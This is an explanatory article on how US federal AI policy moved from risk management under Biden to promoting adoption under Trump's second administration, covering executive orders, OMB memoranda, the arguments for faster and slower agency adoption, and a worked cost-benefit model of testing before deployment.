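# Whether governments should speed up or slow down AI deployment: how United States federal policy moved from managing risk to promoting adoption

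## What the federal government decides about AI, and how its policy changed

United States federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, presidential orders and administrative memoranda that govern how government agencies use AI and how the government treats the companies that build it. Donald Trump's first administration (2017 to 2021), Joe Biden's (2021 to 2025) and Trump's second wrote most of it. All three made federal adoption of AI a priority, as the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They differed over what should come first and how much delay to accept for the sake of safeguards.

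In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration focused on managing risk, requiring federal agencies to follow common safeguards and accept central oversight as a condition of using AI. From January 2025, the second Trump administration shifted to promoting adoption. It treated slow use of AI as the main problem and judged rules by whether they held use back. The difference is one of emphasis, since Biden's officials also pushed agencies to use AI and Trump's kept safeguards for the uses with the most serious effects. Analysts disagree about how much the policy changed.

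### Three separate decisions

Arguments about speeding AI up or slowing it down often run together three decisions that different people make.

One thing the federal government decides is how quickly its own agencies adopt AI. Officials count and regulate this adoption by use case, meaning one particular application of AI by an agency. In 2024, for instance, the Department of Veterans Affairs was developing a system to process medical images and draft diagnostic reports, and the immigration service was developing one to translate documents. Both examples come from *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Because the government is the customer and the employer here, a president can change the pace by instruction, without a new law. Trump did so in June 2026, when he told national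 security agencies in a memorandum to move faster, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

The White House has only indirect influence over how freely companies may deploy AI. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI, or a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool, answers to regulators, Congress and the states. White House instructions affect them by changing what the regulators do.

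Federal officials have the least control over how fast companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies largely set that pace themselves. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary framework for these models, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explained in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. When the White House announced an accord with the industry that September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

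A person can consistently want the Social Security Administration to adopt AI faster and AI laboratories to slow down, because a tool that sorts benefit claims carries different dangers from a new frontier model. Similarly, if AI halves an agency's paperwork, other agencies have a reason to try it, but a laboratory has almost no reason to hurry its next model. However, agencies' decisions about AI can affect laboratories through purchasing. Agencies must now ensure that the language models they buy comply with a set of "unbiased AI principles", according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Such a requirement can change a product that private customers also use.

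### Who decides, and what outlasts a president

Presidents make most AI policy by executive order (EO), a written instruction to federal agencies. An order binds the agencies but gives the public very little to enforce. The AI orders of 2019, 2020 and January 2025 all end with a clause denying that they create any right enforceable against the government in court. An order can also set terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed one on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. The statutes still contain the old term because only Congress can amend them.

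An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a president revokes it or its own terms run out. A president can revoke one in a single sentence. Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders on AI stood throughout Biden's term, and GAO still counted both as sources of current requirements in July 2025. Biden's main AI order, by contrast, lasted less than fifteen months.

The working detail is a level below executive orders, in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Two of them recur in this history: M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024 under Biden, and M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025 under Trump. A memorandum does not lapse automatically when the order behind it is revoked, so M-24-10 stayed in force for ten weeks after Biden's order ended, until OMB withdrew it.

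A chief AI officer in each agency promotes AI and manages its risks. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). These officers track which uses need extra safeguards and can exempt a particular system from some of them in writing, so how fast an agency deploys AI depends partly on their judgement and on how many staff they have.

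A president can reverse an earlier president's policy alone but needs Congress to change a statute. Two statutes matter most for agencies' own use of AI, both printed in the U.S. Code under *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. One of them, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years for ten years. Each agency must then publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. A president can therefore have OMB rewrite the memorandum but cannot lawfully leave agencies without one.

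Congress set much looser requirements for the memorandum's contents. It told OMB to recommend ways of removing barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security, and to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. This leaves OMB wide discretion, and the provision contains no general requirement that agencies test a system or assess its impact before using it. The testing and assessment requirements came from memoranda OMB issued under both presidents, and OMB could drop them without asking Congress.

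The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 says OMB must require each agency to keep a use case inventory, a list of its current and planned uses of AI, and to make it public as far as law and policy allow. The Defense Department is exempt from this requirement, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole Act. Congress set the requirement to last five years, until about early 2028. Trump's 2020 order and M-25-21 also require inventories, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites all three. Unless Congress renews the provision, only the order and the memo will remain, and the executive branch can cancel both by itself. The section of the 2020 statute that created an AI Center of Excellence, a unit at the government's central purchasing agency to help other agencies adopt AI, already expired in December 2025.

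Federal agencies have been slow to meet their legal obligations on AI. The first OMB memorandum under the 2020 Act was due in September 2021, but OMB issued M-24-10 two and a half years after that. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for fully meeting their AI requirements. By July 2025, GAO reported, three agencies had carried out a total of four. At that point GAO counted 94 current government-wide requirements in laws, orders and memoranda, and ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in carrying them out. Responsibility has continued to shift since then. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio and a task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

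States can regulate companies that deploy AI within their borders, but they have little control over how federal agencies use it. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Trump nonetheless targeted state AI laws in December 2025 with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register.

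### Promotion before the present dispute

The federal government already wanted agencies to use AI before 2025. In February 2019 Trump signed EO 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), which launched the American AI Initiative. Most of it concerned research money, government data, computing resources and training. But one of its six objectives was to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and Trump told OMB to write guidance for regulators along those lines.

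On 3 December 2020, Trump issued EO 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which dealt directly with government use of AI. He encouraged agencies to keep using AI and listed their existing uses, from fighting fraud to modelling the weather. The White House presented the order in its summary, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, as guidance for agencies' adoption of AI.

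The order also restrained agencies. It set nine principles, including accuracy, security, regular monitoring and accountability. Agencies were to look for uses where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", a more cautious test than requiring benefits to be merely greater than risks. They had to list their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year, check existing systems against the principles, and fix or retire those that fell short. The order did not cover defence, intelligence, research, or AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

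Trump justified this combination in 2020 by saying that continued adoption would depend heavily on public trust, so agencies had to use AI in ways that earned it. On that view, safeguards are partly a way to speed up adoption. Biden's officials could build on the order without contradicting it, and in 2022 Congress told OMB to consider the order's principles when writing guidance.

### What happened in January 2025

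Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, EO 14110, through EO 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He signed EO 14179, the order specifically about AI, three days later. Many accounts get the revocation slightly wrong.

EO 14148 revoked EO 14110, Biden's order on AI. Trump said so in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). EO 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes Biden's order as already "revoked". But the statement of purpose in EO 14179 ends with a sentence about revoking existing AI policies, so it is easy to credit the revocation to that order by mistake. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws does so, as does an entry in the policy database of the OECD (2026),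 an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD entry also wrongly dates EO 14179 to 20 January.

EO 14148 revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to immigration, and its stated reasons do not mention AI. The new administration set out its AI policy only on January 23, when Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and gave OMB 60 days to revise its AI memoranda. Until OMB revised them, agencies still had to follow those memoranda, even though Biden's order had been revoked.

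GAO gives most of the dates below up to July 2025, and the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists several of the orders that followed.

- 11 February 2019: Trump signs EO 13859, which launches the American AI Initiative.
- December 2020: Trump signs EO 13960 on agencies' use of AI (3 December), and the AI in Government Act becomes law (27 December).
- 23 December 2022: The Advancing American AI Act becomes law and puts use case inventories on a statutory footing.
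- 30 October 2023: Biden signs EO 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- March 2024: OMB issues M-24-10, with common safeguards for agencies' riskier uses.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes EO 14110 through EO 14148.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs EO 14179 on removing barriers to American AI leadership.
- 3 April 2025: OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21.
- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
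- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order on a national framework and state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order that creates a voluntary framework for frontier models.
- September and October 2026: The White House announces an accord with AI companies, then hands its AI portfolio to Clayton.

### How deep the change went

In May 2025 Brookings compared OMB's new memoranda with the ones they replaced and found that most of the policy had stayed the same. The new memoranda kept chief AI officers, inventories, governance boards and risk controls, and Brookings' analysts found the similarities on purchasing more striking than the differences. By contrast, the OECD's entry on EO 14179 describes the order as "a fundamental reorientation" away from risk management and towards removing regulatory barriers.

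Brookings and the OECD disagree partly because they looked at different things. Brookings compared the rules for agencies' own use of AI, line by line. The OECD entry covers the direction of policy as a whole, including how the government treats companies, and the stated purpose of that policy clearly changed. The entry overstates one point when it says EO 14179 immediately revoked all actions taken under Biden's order. Trump instead ordered agencies to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind the ones that stood in the way of his policy. Brookings's finding of continuity is therefore the better account of the written rules for agencies as of spring 2025. But Brookings reached it before the AI Action Plan and the order on state laws, and before agencies had shown how they would apply the safeguards that OMB kept.

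## The arguments for faster and slower adoption

The best-known advocates of faster AI adoption in government accept some safeguards, and most advocates of restraint expect AI to be useful. They disagree about whether the government is more likely to adopt it too slowly or too quickly. Their arguments are about agencies' own use of AI and mostly do not apply to the 2026 dispute over slowing frontier models.

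### People who are already waiting

An agency that delays a useful tool leaves people with the service they have now, which may be poor. Researchers and former officials made this case to OMB in November 2023, after it asked for comments on its draft of M-24-10. Their letter came from Stanford RegLab (2023), a university laboratory that works with agencies on data and AI. They wrote that 97% of unemployment claimants got their benefits on time before the pandemic, but that the share fell below 60% when applications surged. They put the error rate in human decisions on eligibility for food aid at 44%.

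The signatories argued that delay and error were already hurting people and that AI could reduce both, as trials had suggested at the Social Security Administration, where software looked for errors in draft decisions. They also argued that safeguards take time and, for many tools, such as software that turns paper forms into text, prevent hardly any harm. They concluded that agencies should not have to put such tools through the full set of checks. They also wanted agencies to compare AI with present performance instead of perfection, so that a tool with some bias could go ahead if the existing process was more biased.

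Even if all of this about the suffering is true, AI may not be the remedy. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who signed the letter, gives some reasons for doubt in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024). She recalls working with California's unemployment department during the pandemic, when none of its 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems worked as a whole and officials had spent eleven years trying to buy a new one. Her example of success is a tax-filing tool from the Internal Revenue Service that, as far as she knew, used no AI. 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average.

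Fast adoption can also hurt the people who are waiting. Medicare planned to test AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that a model could wrongly flag a necessary treatment as suspicious, and so delay or deny it. The argument that delay harms people is therefore strong for software that reads forms or finds records, but much weaker for software that helps decide claims.

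### Competition and the spread of technology

The administration's case for speed relies heavily on competition with other countries, above all China. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Lynne Parker, then a senior White House science official, said in a White House announcement in April 2025 that American leadership in AI "starts with" using the technology inside the federal government.

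The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why using a technology might matter as much as inventing it. In past industrial revolutions, he told Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, the countries that came to lead were those that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the inventions. Ding calls the ability to spread technologies diffusion capacity and distinguishes it from innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs.

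Ding (2023) applied the distinction to China in Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average rank on diffusion was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. He argued that analysts who looked only at innovation had overrated the Soviet Union in the same way.

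The argument is that national strength depends on using AI widely, that federal agencies are large users whose example matters, and that the country therefore loses ground when they adopt AI slowly. Ding's work supports only the first of these claims. His indicators include links between businesses and universities, but none measures how fast agencies adopt technology. He recommended community colleges, training for AI workers and technology centres for small firms. He also told the senators claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

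Ding nevertheless thinks the United States should concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. In 2023 he estimated that Chinese language models were years behind American ones. The gap is now months, so there is less support for his reassurance about regulation. But the weak point in the administration's version of the argument is still the link between federal offices and the wider economy. Federal purchasing, training and open data could plausibly help AI spread, yet neither Ding nor the White House shows that looser safeguards in agencies would do so.

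### Learning by using

Agencies cannot find out everything they need to know about an AI system before they use it. A model built on one hospital's patients may do far worse at another. Staff may rely too heavily on its advice, ignore it or overrule it. Stanford RegLab therefore concluded that agencies should test AI in real work and keep adjusting it, rather than specify technology in detail, buy it once and then maintain it. In one project with the Labor Department, researchers ran a randomised test of how an AI system fitted into claims examiners' work.

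The electrification of factories gives some support for starting early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines, which they could learn to do only by experimenting. If agencies must reorganise their work around AI in a similar way, each year of waiting delays the whole process.

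One objection to learning by use is that people can be harmed in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Real use exposed the fault, as advocates of learning by use would predict, but patients bore the consequences of the tool's errors.

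An agency also learns very little from using AI unless someone compares the results with what would have happened otherwise. So this argument supports small trials with good measurement, but not rapid deployment.

### Procedures that nobody weighs

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley makes a more general complaint about American government. He argues that procedures are never neutral, because whatever slows an agency down helps those who prefer things as they are. In his view, lawyers nonetheless treat procedures as the source of agencies' legitimacy and accountability and rarely consider their drawbacks, so procedures accumulate past the point where they do any good.

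Bagley's best evidence comes from a Republican bill in Congress to add hearings, analysis and court review to major regulations. Republicans hoped these procedures would stop many of the regulations, and Democrats objected that they would. Bagley asks why, if adding procedures so obviously blocks action, nobody on the left proposes removing some.

Pahlka applies this thinking to AI and adds a mechanism, which she calls the cascade of rigidity. Congress or the White House writes a flexible rule, and each layer of the bureaucracy then narrows it, because an official risks less by blocking a project than by approving it. For example, federal security law offers about 300 protective measures for software teams to choose from. Pahlka writes that in practice reviewers make teams implement all 300, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing. She saw the same pattern starting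 with AI when a health official told researchers that certain data programmes could not use "algorithms", a term broad enough to include most arithmetic.

The rules can also conflict with older ones. Of 25 agencies that planned racial equity studies under an earlier Biden order, 21 reported serious data problems, which Pahlka attributes largely to privacy and paperwork laws. Rules for AI could also cover harmless old technology. *Runaway Bureaucracy Could Make Common Uses of AI Worse, Even Mail Delivery* (Ho and Bagley, 2024) gives the example of post office machines, which have read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. People don't need a right to opt out of having a machine read their envelopes.

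The second Trump administration agreed with much of this diagnosis. In April 2025 the White House rejected the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" and redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". It still promised strong protections for privacy and civil rights.

These critics are connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Daniel Ho and Pahlka both signed the RegLab letter, Ho wrote with Bagley, and Pahlka thanks Ho and Bagley in her essay. Some of Pahlka's forecasts also depend on agencies reading the rules in the worst possible way. She warns that public consultation could take four years, but that is the average for notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual procedure for issuing regulations. The RegLab letter describes ways to consult the public outside that procedure. OMB had already clarified the passage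 that worried her most, on whether negative public feedback must stop a project.

Defenders of procedure reply that it gives affected people a hearing and makes it harder for interest groups to capture an agency. Bagley grants that procedure does some of this, though less directly than lawyers assume. Pahlka says that government needs constraints on AI and that loosening them too far would be a mistake. Her main remedy is skilled staff, without whom neither strict nor loose rules work well. A president cannot supply skilled staff by deleting requirements, and Brookings found that job postings for federal AI specialists fell after the 2025 staff cuts.

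### Errors that people cannot escape

The first argument for restraint is that government agencies are monopolies. Veterans and asylum seekers cannot switch agencies the way a customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can switch banks, so an agency does not lose customers when its software fails and may not notice the failure. The people who depend on it need protection in advance and a way to appeal afterwards. Langevin has this dependence in mind when she warns that people may experience AI as an "unaccountable gatekeeper" to benefits and care.

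Advocates of faster adoption can use the same premise. People cannot switch to another agency when theirs is slow, and those who waited for unemployment benefits in 2020 were as stuck as anyone harmed by an algorithm would be. Being unable to leave makes both slow service and algorithmic errors worse, so it is a better argument for appeals, which help whether a person or a machine made the mistake, than for delaying adoption.

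A faulty system also makes the same mistake in every similar case. If software wrongly rejects 2% of a million claims, that affects 20,000 people, who probably have something in common that the software handles badly, such as an unusual work history. Human examiners make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary more from one examiner to the next, so a claimant may have better luck with another one. If many agencies rely on the same underlying model, a single weakness can affect all of them. Automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia have already caused serious hardship, and the Dutch scandal helped bring down a government, as Brookings notes.

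However, a uniform error is easier to correct. An agency can fix one program in a day, while retraining thousands of examiners takes years and may not work. If the examiners were wrong in 4% of cases, the software would still have halved the number of people harmed. But an agency must find an error before it can fix it, so it needs testing before deployment, monitoring afterward, or both.

### Deference and responsibility

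Both administrations have relied on human oversight as a safeguard, but critics doubt that it works as well as it sounds. An official who reviews hundreds of machine recommendations a day may start approving them by habit. When one is wrong, the official can blame the software, and the vendor can say that the official made the decision. Brookings points out that an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step to find its cause, but often cannot do so with AI.

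Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, draws on earlier scholarship to argue that such systems shift authority from officials to technical tools, and that heavy use of private vendors makes it even harder to say who is responsible. This claim is mainly theoretical. Research cited in Stanford RegLab's letter suggests that people sometimes defer to AI too much and sometimes too little, so an agency has to test whether deference is a problem in a given office.

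Officials could also avoid responsibility long before AI. In 2017 the Pentagon's digital service held a contest to find security flaws in its software, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. When he applied for a job there, the personnel office rejected him because his CV did not match the wording of the job description. A staff member suggested that he sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. Pahlka tells this story to show how officials can protect a process from criticism by removing all judgement from it. It becomes harder to tell who is responsible whenever staff can attribute a decision to a procedure or a model. Naming an official who must answer for the result would help in both cases.

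### What is hard to undo

One argument for caution is that agencies should avoid steps they cannot reverse, because nobody knows in advance which AI systems will work poorly. An agency can switch off a system in an afternoon, but rehiring the people it replaced and rebuilding the records and habits lost when they left is harder.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that Trump launched in early 2025 to cut waste using technology, made this a practical concern. Elon Musk, its best-known figure, raised the idea of replacing government workers with AI, according to Frazier (2025), in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*. The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, a Harvard commentary on DOGE, observed that few people imagine the government can go back to how it was, even if a later administration wants to. Pahlka's experience in California suggests why, since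 knowledge of how an old system works may exist only in a few employees' heads.

However, this argument gives a good reason to delay job cuts but much less reason to delay the software, because the dismissals are the part that is hard to reverse. An agency could adopt AI quickly and keep its staff until the tool was shown to work. Inaction can also do permanent damage. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if agencies move too slowly, basic public functions may shift to less accountable private companies. They note that people already ask commercial chatbots for help with tax and welfare rules.

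### Enforcement and executive power

Governments have traditionally needed large numbers of people to watch, investigate and punish. Those people can refuse improper orders, leak them or run out of time, which limits what a leader can do. Software that automatically monitors and flags people removes part of that limit. On this view, automated enforcement can strengthen the president against Congress, the courts and the public even if every system works correctly.

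Frazier writes that AI might concentrate power "further away from citizen oversight". He cites a Reuters report that DOGE used AI to monitor staff communications in at least one agency for criticism of the president. Dedyaev compared thirty uses of AI in American government and found that the federal government mostly used it for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight, while cities tended to use it for everyday services.

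Dedyaev chose the cases to illustrate patterns, so they do not show how common each kind of use is. In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted 86 law enforcement uses at the Department of Homeland Security and 170 at the Justice Department, together only about 7% of the more than 3,600 uses that agencies reported. But the inventories leave out the Defense Department and DOGE, and one surveillance system may affect more people than a hundred tools for sorting documents.

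Bagley answered a version of this worry during Trump's first term, arguing that administrative law outlasts any president and that rules designed around fear of a bad president may do more harm than the president would. This is a fair point about procedures that slow every agency down, but it is much less persuasive about tools for monitoring critics, because a later president would inherit those too. The concern about power justifies strict limits on surveillance and enforcement, but it has almost no bearing on how fast a veterans' hospital should adopt software that reads scans.

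### Safeguards as a condition of adoption

Some writers argue that governments need not choose between speed and safety. They say that staff will not use AI tools they distrust and the public will not accept them, so an agency that skips safeguards will adopt AI more slowly. Trump gave much the same reason for the principles in his 2020 order. In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson calls governance an essential component of AI innovation, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff".

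Narayanan and Kapoor base this view on cases where AI has spread slowly. They had earlier collected about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail, as Epic's customers discovered. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could only expand testing on real roads as fast as safety allowed. If they are right, repealing a safeguard will not bring rapid adoption in high-stakes work, because the unreliability that made people cautious will remain.

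The essay dates from April 2025, and AI has become far more capable since. A reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection matters a great deal for forecasts about the whole economy but less for a benefits office, where a wrong decision harms the claimant just as much however advanced the model is.

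Surveys show distrust. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center study cited by Langevin, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. According to Pew figures in the Brookings report, about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, up from 37% four years earlier. Frazier writes that nearly 60% worry that the government will regulate AI too little, while 21% worry that it will go too far.

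None of these figures shows that safeguards make people more willing to use AI. Trust may depend more on whether a service works. In the survey of people who used the tax-filing tool, 86% said that it had increased their trust in the Internal Revenue Service. In a survey of more than 13,000 airline passengers that Brookings describes, opinions of airport security improved because officers communicated better, not because facial recognition had shortened the queues. Similarly, federal technologists told Brookings that supportive managers and White House directives had given them room to experiment, which suggests that some hesitant employees want permission more than protection.

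The argument that safeguards speed adoption is most convincing when a safeguard removes a doubt that was holding people back. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples from outside government: a 2000 law that helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 that led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Testing can remove doubts within an agency if it shows staff where a tool is reliable, but a form that nobody reads cannot. Failures also support the argument. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an example of how moving too quickly loses public trust.

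### Facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts that somebody could check. Randomised tests like the Labor Department's could measure how often examiners make mistakes with and without AI, and whether reviewers catch bad recommendations. Ordinary record-keeping could show how many months an impact assessment adds. Whether federal adoption strengthens the United States against China is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer because so many other things affect the outcome.

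Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. In the earlier example, software halves the number of wrongful rejections but concentrates the remaining ones on people with unusual work histories. Someone who cares mainly about the total would adopt it, while someone who thinks the state must treat claimants equally might refuse or insist on fixing it first. People also disagree about whether a harm caused by a new system is worse than an equal harm caused by leaving a backlog alone, and whether a claimant is owed a human hearing even when the machine is more accurate. Some may believe that automated enforcement would catch more fraud but not want any president to have it.

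Arguments about legitimacy mix questions that evidence can answer with questions it can't. Bagley separates legal legitimacy, roughly whether an agency has lawful authority, from sociological legitimacy, whether people accept that authority. A survey can measure acceptance before and after an agency adds a safeguard or speeds up its service, but it can't settle what the agency owes people who would have settled for less.

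## When a test before deployment is worth the delay

Testing an AI system before deployment delays its benefits by months if the system is good, while skipping the test leads to financial losses and injuries if it is bad. An agency can address part of the dispute over speed by making rough estimates of both and comparing them.

### The calculation

Suppose an agency has a system ready and can either deploy it today or test it first. Eight quantities matter:

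- p: the chance that the system is harmful
- q: the chance that the test catches a harmful system
- h: the harm from a bad system in each month of use
- D: the months before anyone notices that harm
- R: the cost of undoing it
- b: the monthly benefit of a good system
- T: the months that testing takes
- C: the cost of running the test

If the agency deploys immediately and the system is harmful, the loss is h per month for D months, plus R to remedy the harm. If the probability that the system is harmful is p, the expected loss is p·(h·D + R).

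If the agency tests first, it pays C whatever happens. If the system is good, with probability 1 − p, the agency also gives up T months of benefit, for an expected loss of (1 − p)·b·T. If the system is harmful, the test has probability q of catching it, in which case the agency avoids the whole loss. If the test misses the harm, the agency suffers the same loss, only later. Testing therefore cuts the expected harm from p·(h·D + R) to p·(1 − q)·(h·D + R), a saving of p·q·(h·D + R).

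Testing first is better when the saving exceeds the cost:

p·q·(h·D + R) > (1 − p)·b·T + C

This assumes that a harmful system has no benefits, that a later loss matters as much as an immediate one, and that the test never rejects a good system. The last assumption makes testing look better than it is. If a test wrongly rejected 5% of good systems, and each would have produced $120m over its life, the right-hand side would grow by several million dollars.

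Suppose, as an invented example, that p = 0.1, q = 0.7, h = $5m, D = 12, R = $100m, b = $2m, T = 6 and C = $0.5m. The saving is 0.07 × ($60m + $100m) = $11.2m. The cost is 0.9 × $12m + $0.5m = $11.3m. The two are almost equal, so fairly small changes in these values would make one choice clearly better.

| Change to the example | Saving from testing | Cost of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
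| None | $11.2m | $11.3m | Almost a tie |
| Harm takes 24 months to notice | $15.4m | $11.3m | Test first |
| Undoing the harm costs $20m | $5.6m | $11.3m | Deploy now |
| Chance of harm is 5% | $5.6m | $11.9m | Deploy now |
| Chance of harm is 20% | $22.4m | $10.1m | Test first |
| Test takes 3 months but catches only 40% of harmful systems | $6.4m | $5.9m | Test first |

In this example, the agency only needs to know whether p is above or below about 10%, though for a new kind of system even that may be a guess.

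Detection time and reversibility deserve as much attention as the test itself, because an agency can change both. If better monitoring let it spot harm in three months, the saving from a prior test would drop to about $8m and immediate deployment would be better. Keeping its old process running might lower R enough to have the same effect. With R at zero, harm would have to go unnoticed for 32 months before the test paid for itself. D and R often rise together, though, because two years of wrong decisions take more work to undo than one. If both doubled, the saving would be $22.4m, twice the original figure.

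The last row of the table shows that a short, mediocre test can be better than a long, good one. Each month of testing costs $1.8m in expected benefit, and each percentage point added to q, the chance of catching a harmful system, is worth $0.16m. An extra month is therefore worth having only if it raises q by more than 11 points.

### Starting with a pilot

A pilot lowers h by exposing fewer people. If the agency begins with a tenth of its offices, h falls to $0.5m. If nothing else changed, testing before the pilot would save $7.4m instead of $11.2m. In practice, b and R would shrink too. With all three at a tenth of their full size, a prior test would save $1.1m and cost $1.6m, so the agency should start the pilot without one.

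The pilot can then serve as the test for the full rollout. Over six months, the agency loses slightly less benefit than it would with a laboratory test, because a tenth of its offices already have the system, but people in those offices suffer if the system is bad. On these numbers, the two effects nearly cancel out. The pilot is clearly better if real use reveals faults that a laboratory would miss. If the pilot raised q from 0.7 to 0.8 and cost the same $0.5m to run, the agency would be about $1.5m better off than if it deployed everywhere at once.

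In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Gaurav Tewari (2026) models the same three choices for a company. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills the company builds exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari also finds that fast progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment, if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. The model covers a company's own profits and leaves out harm to outsiders, so it is more relevant to buying AI than to protecting people from it.

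### The value of waiting

Environmental economists studying a similar problem in the 1970s called the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. Clearing the forest later yields 140 units of benefit, while preserving it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. By waiting, the government can find out which is true and choose the better option, which it can't do if it clears the forest now.

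Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain (p), the decision is hard to reverse (R) and the government can learn something in the meantime (q). If q is zero, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and delay is pure loss, however large the possible harm. Irreversibility alone is therefore a weak argument for delay. Those who favor waiting must also be able to say what the agency will learn from it, and how.

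Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguished two ways of learning about a project. Independent learning comes from research that does not require the project to go ahead, as when biologists study a forest's medicinal plants without felling it. Dependent learning comes only from the project itself, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing at least some of the project, but perhaps only a small part, since a few exploratory wells may answer the question without a whole oilfield.

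Economists writing about AI have split along the same line.

### When damage may be irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. They assume that society learns about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

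A planner should let a sector adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that a disaster strikes now, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, multiplied by the lasting harm of being stuck. The expected loss shrinks as years pass without a disaster, so adoption should be gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors and typically speeding up later.

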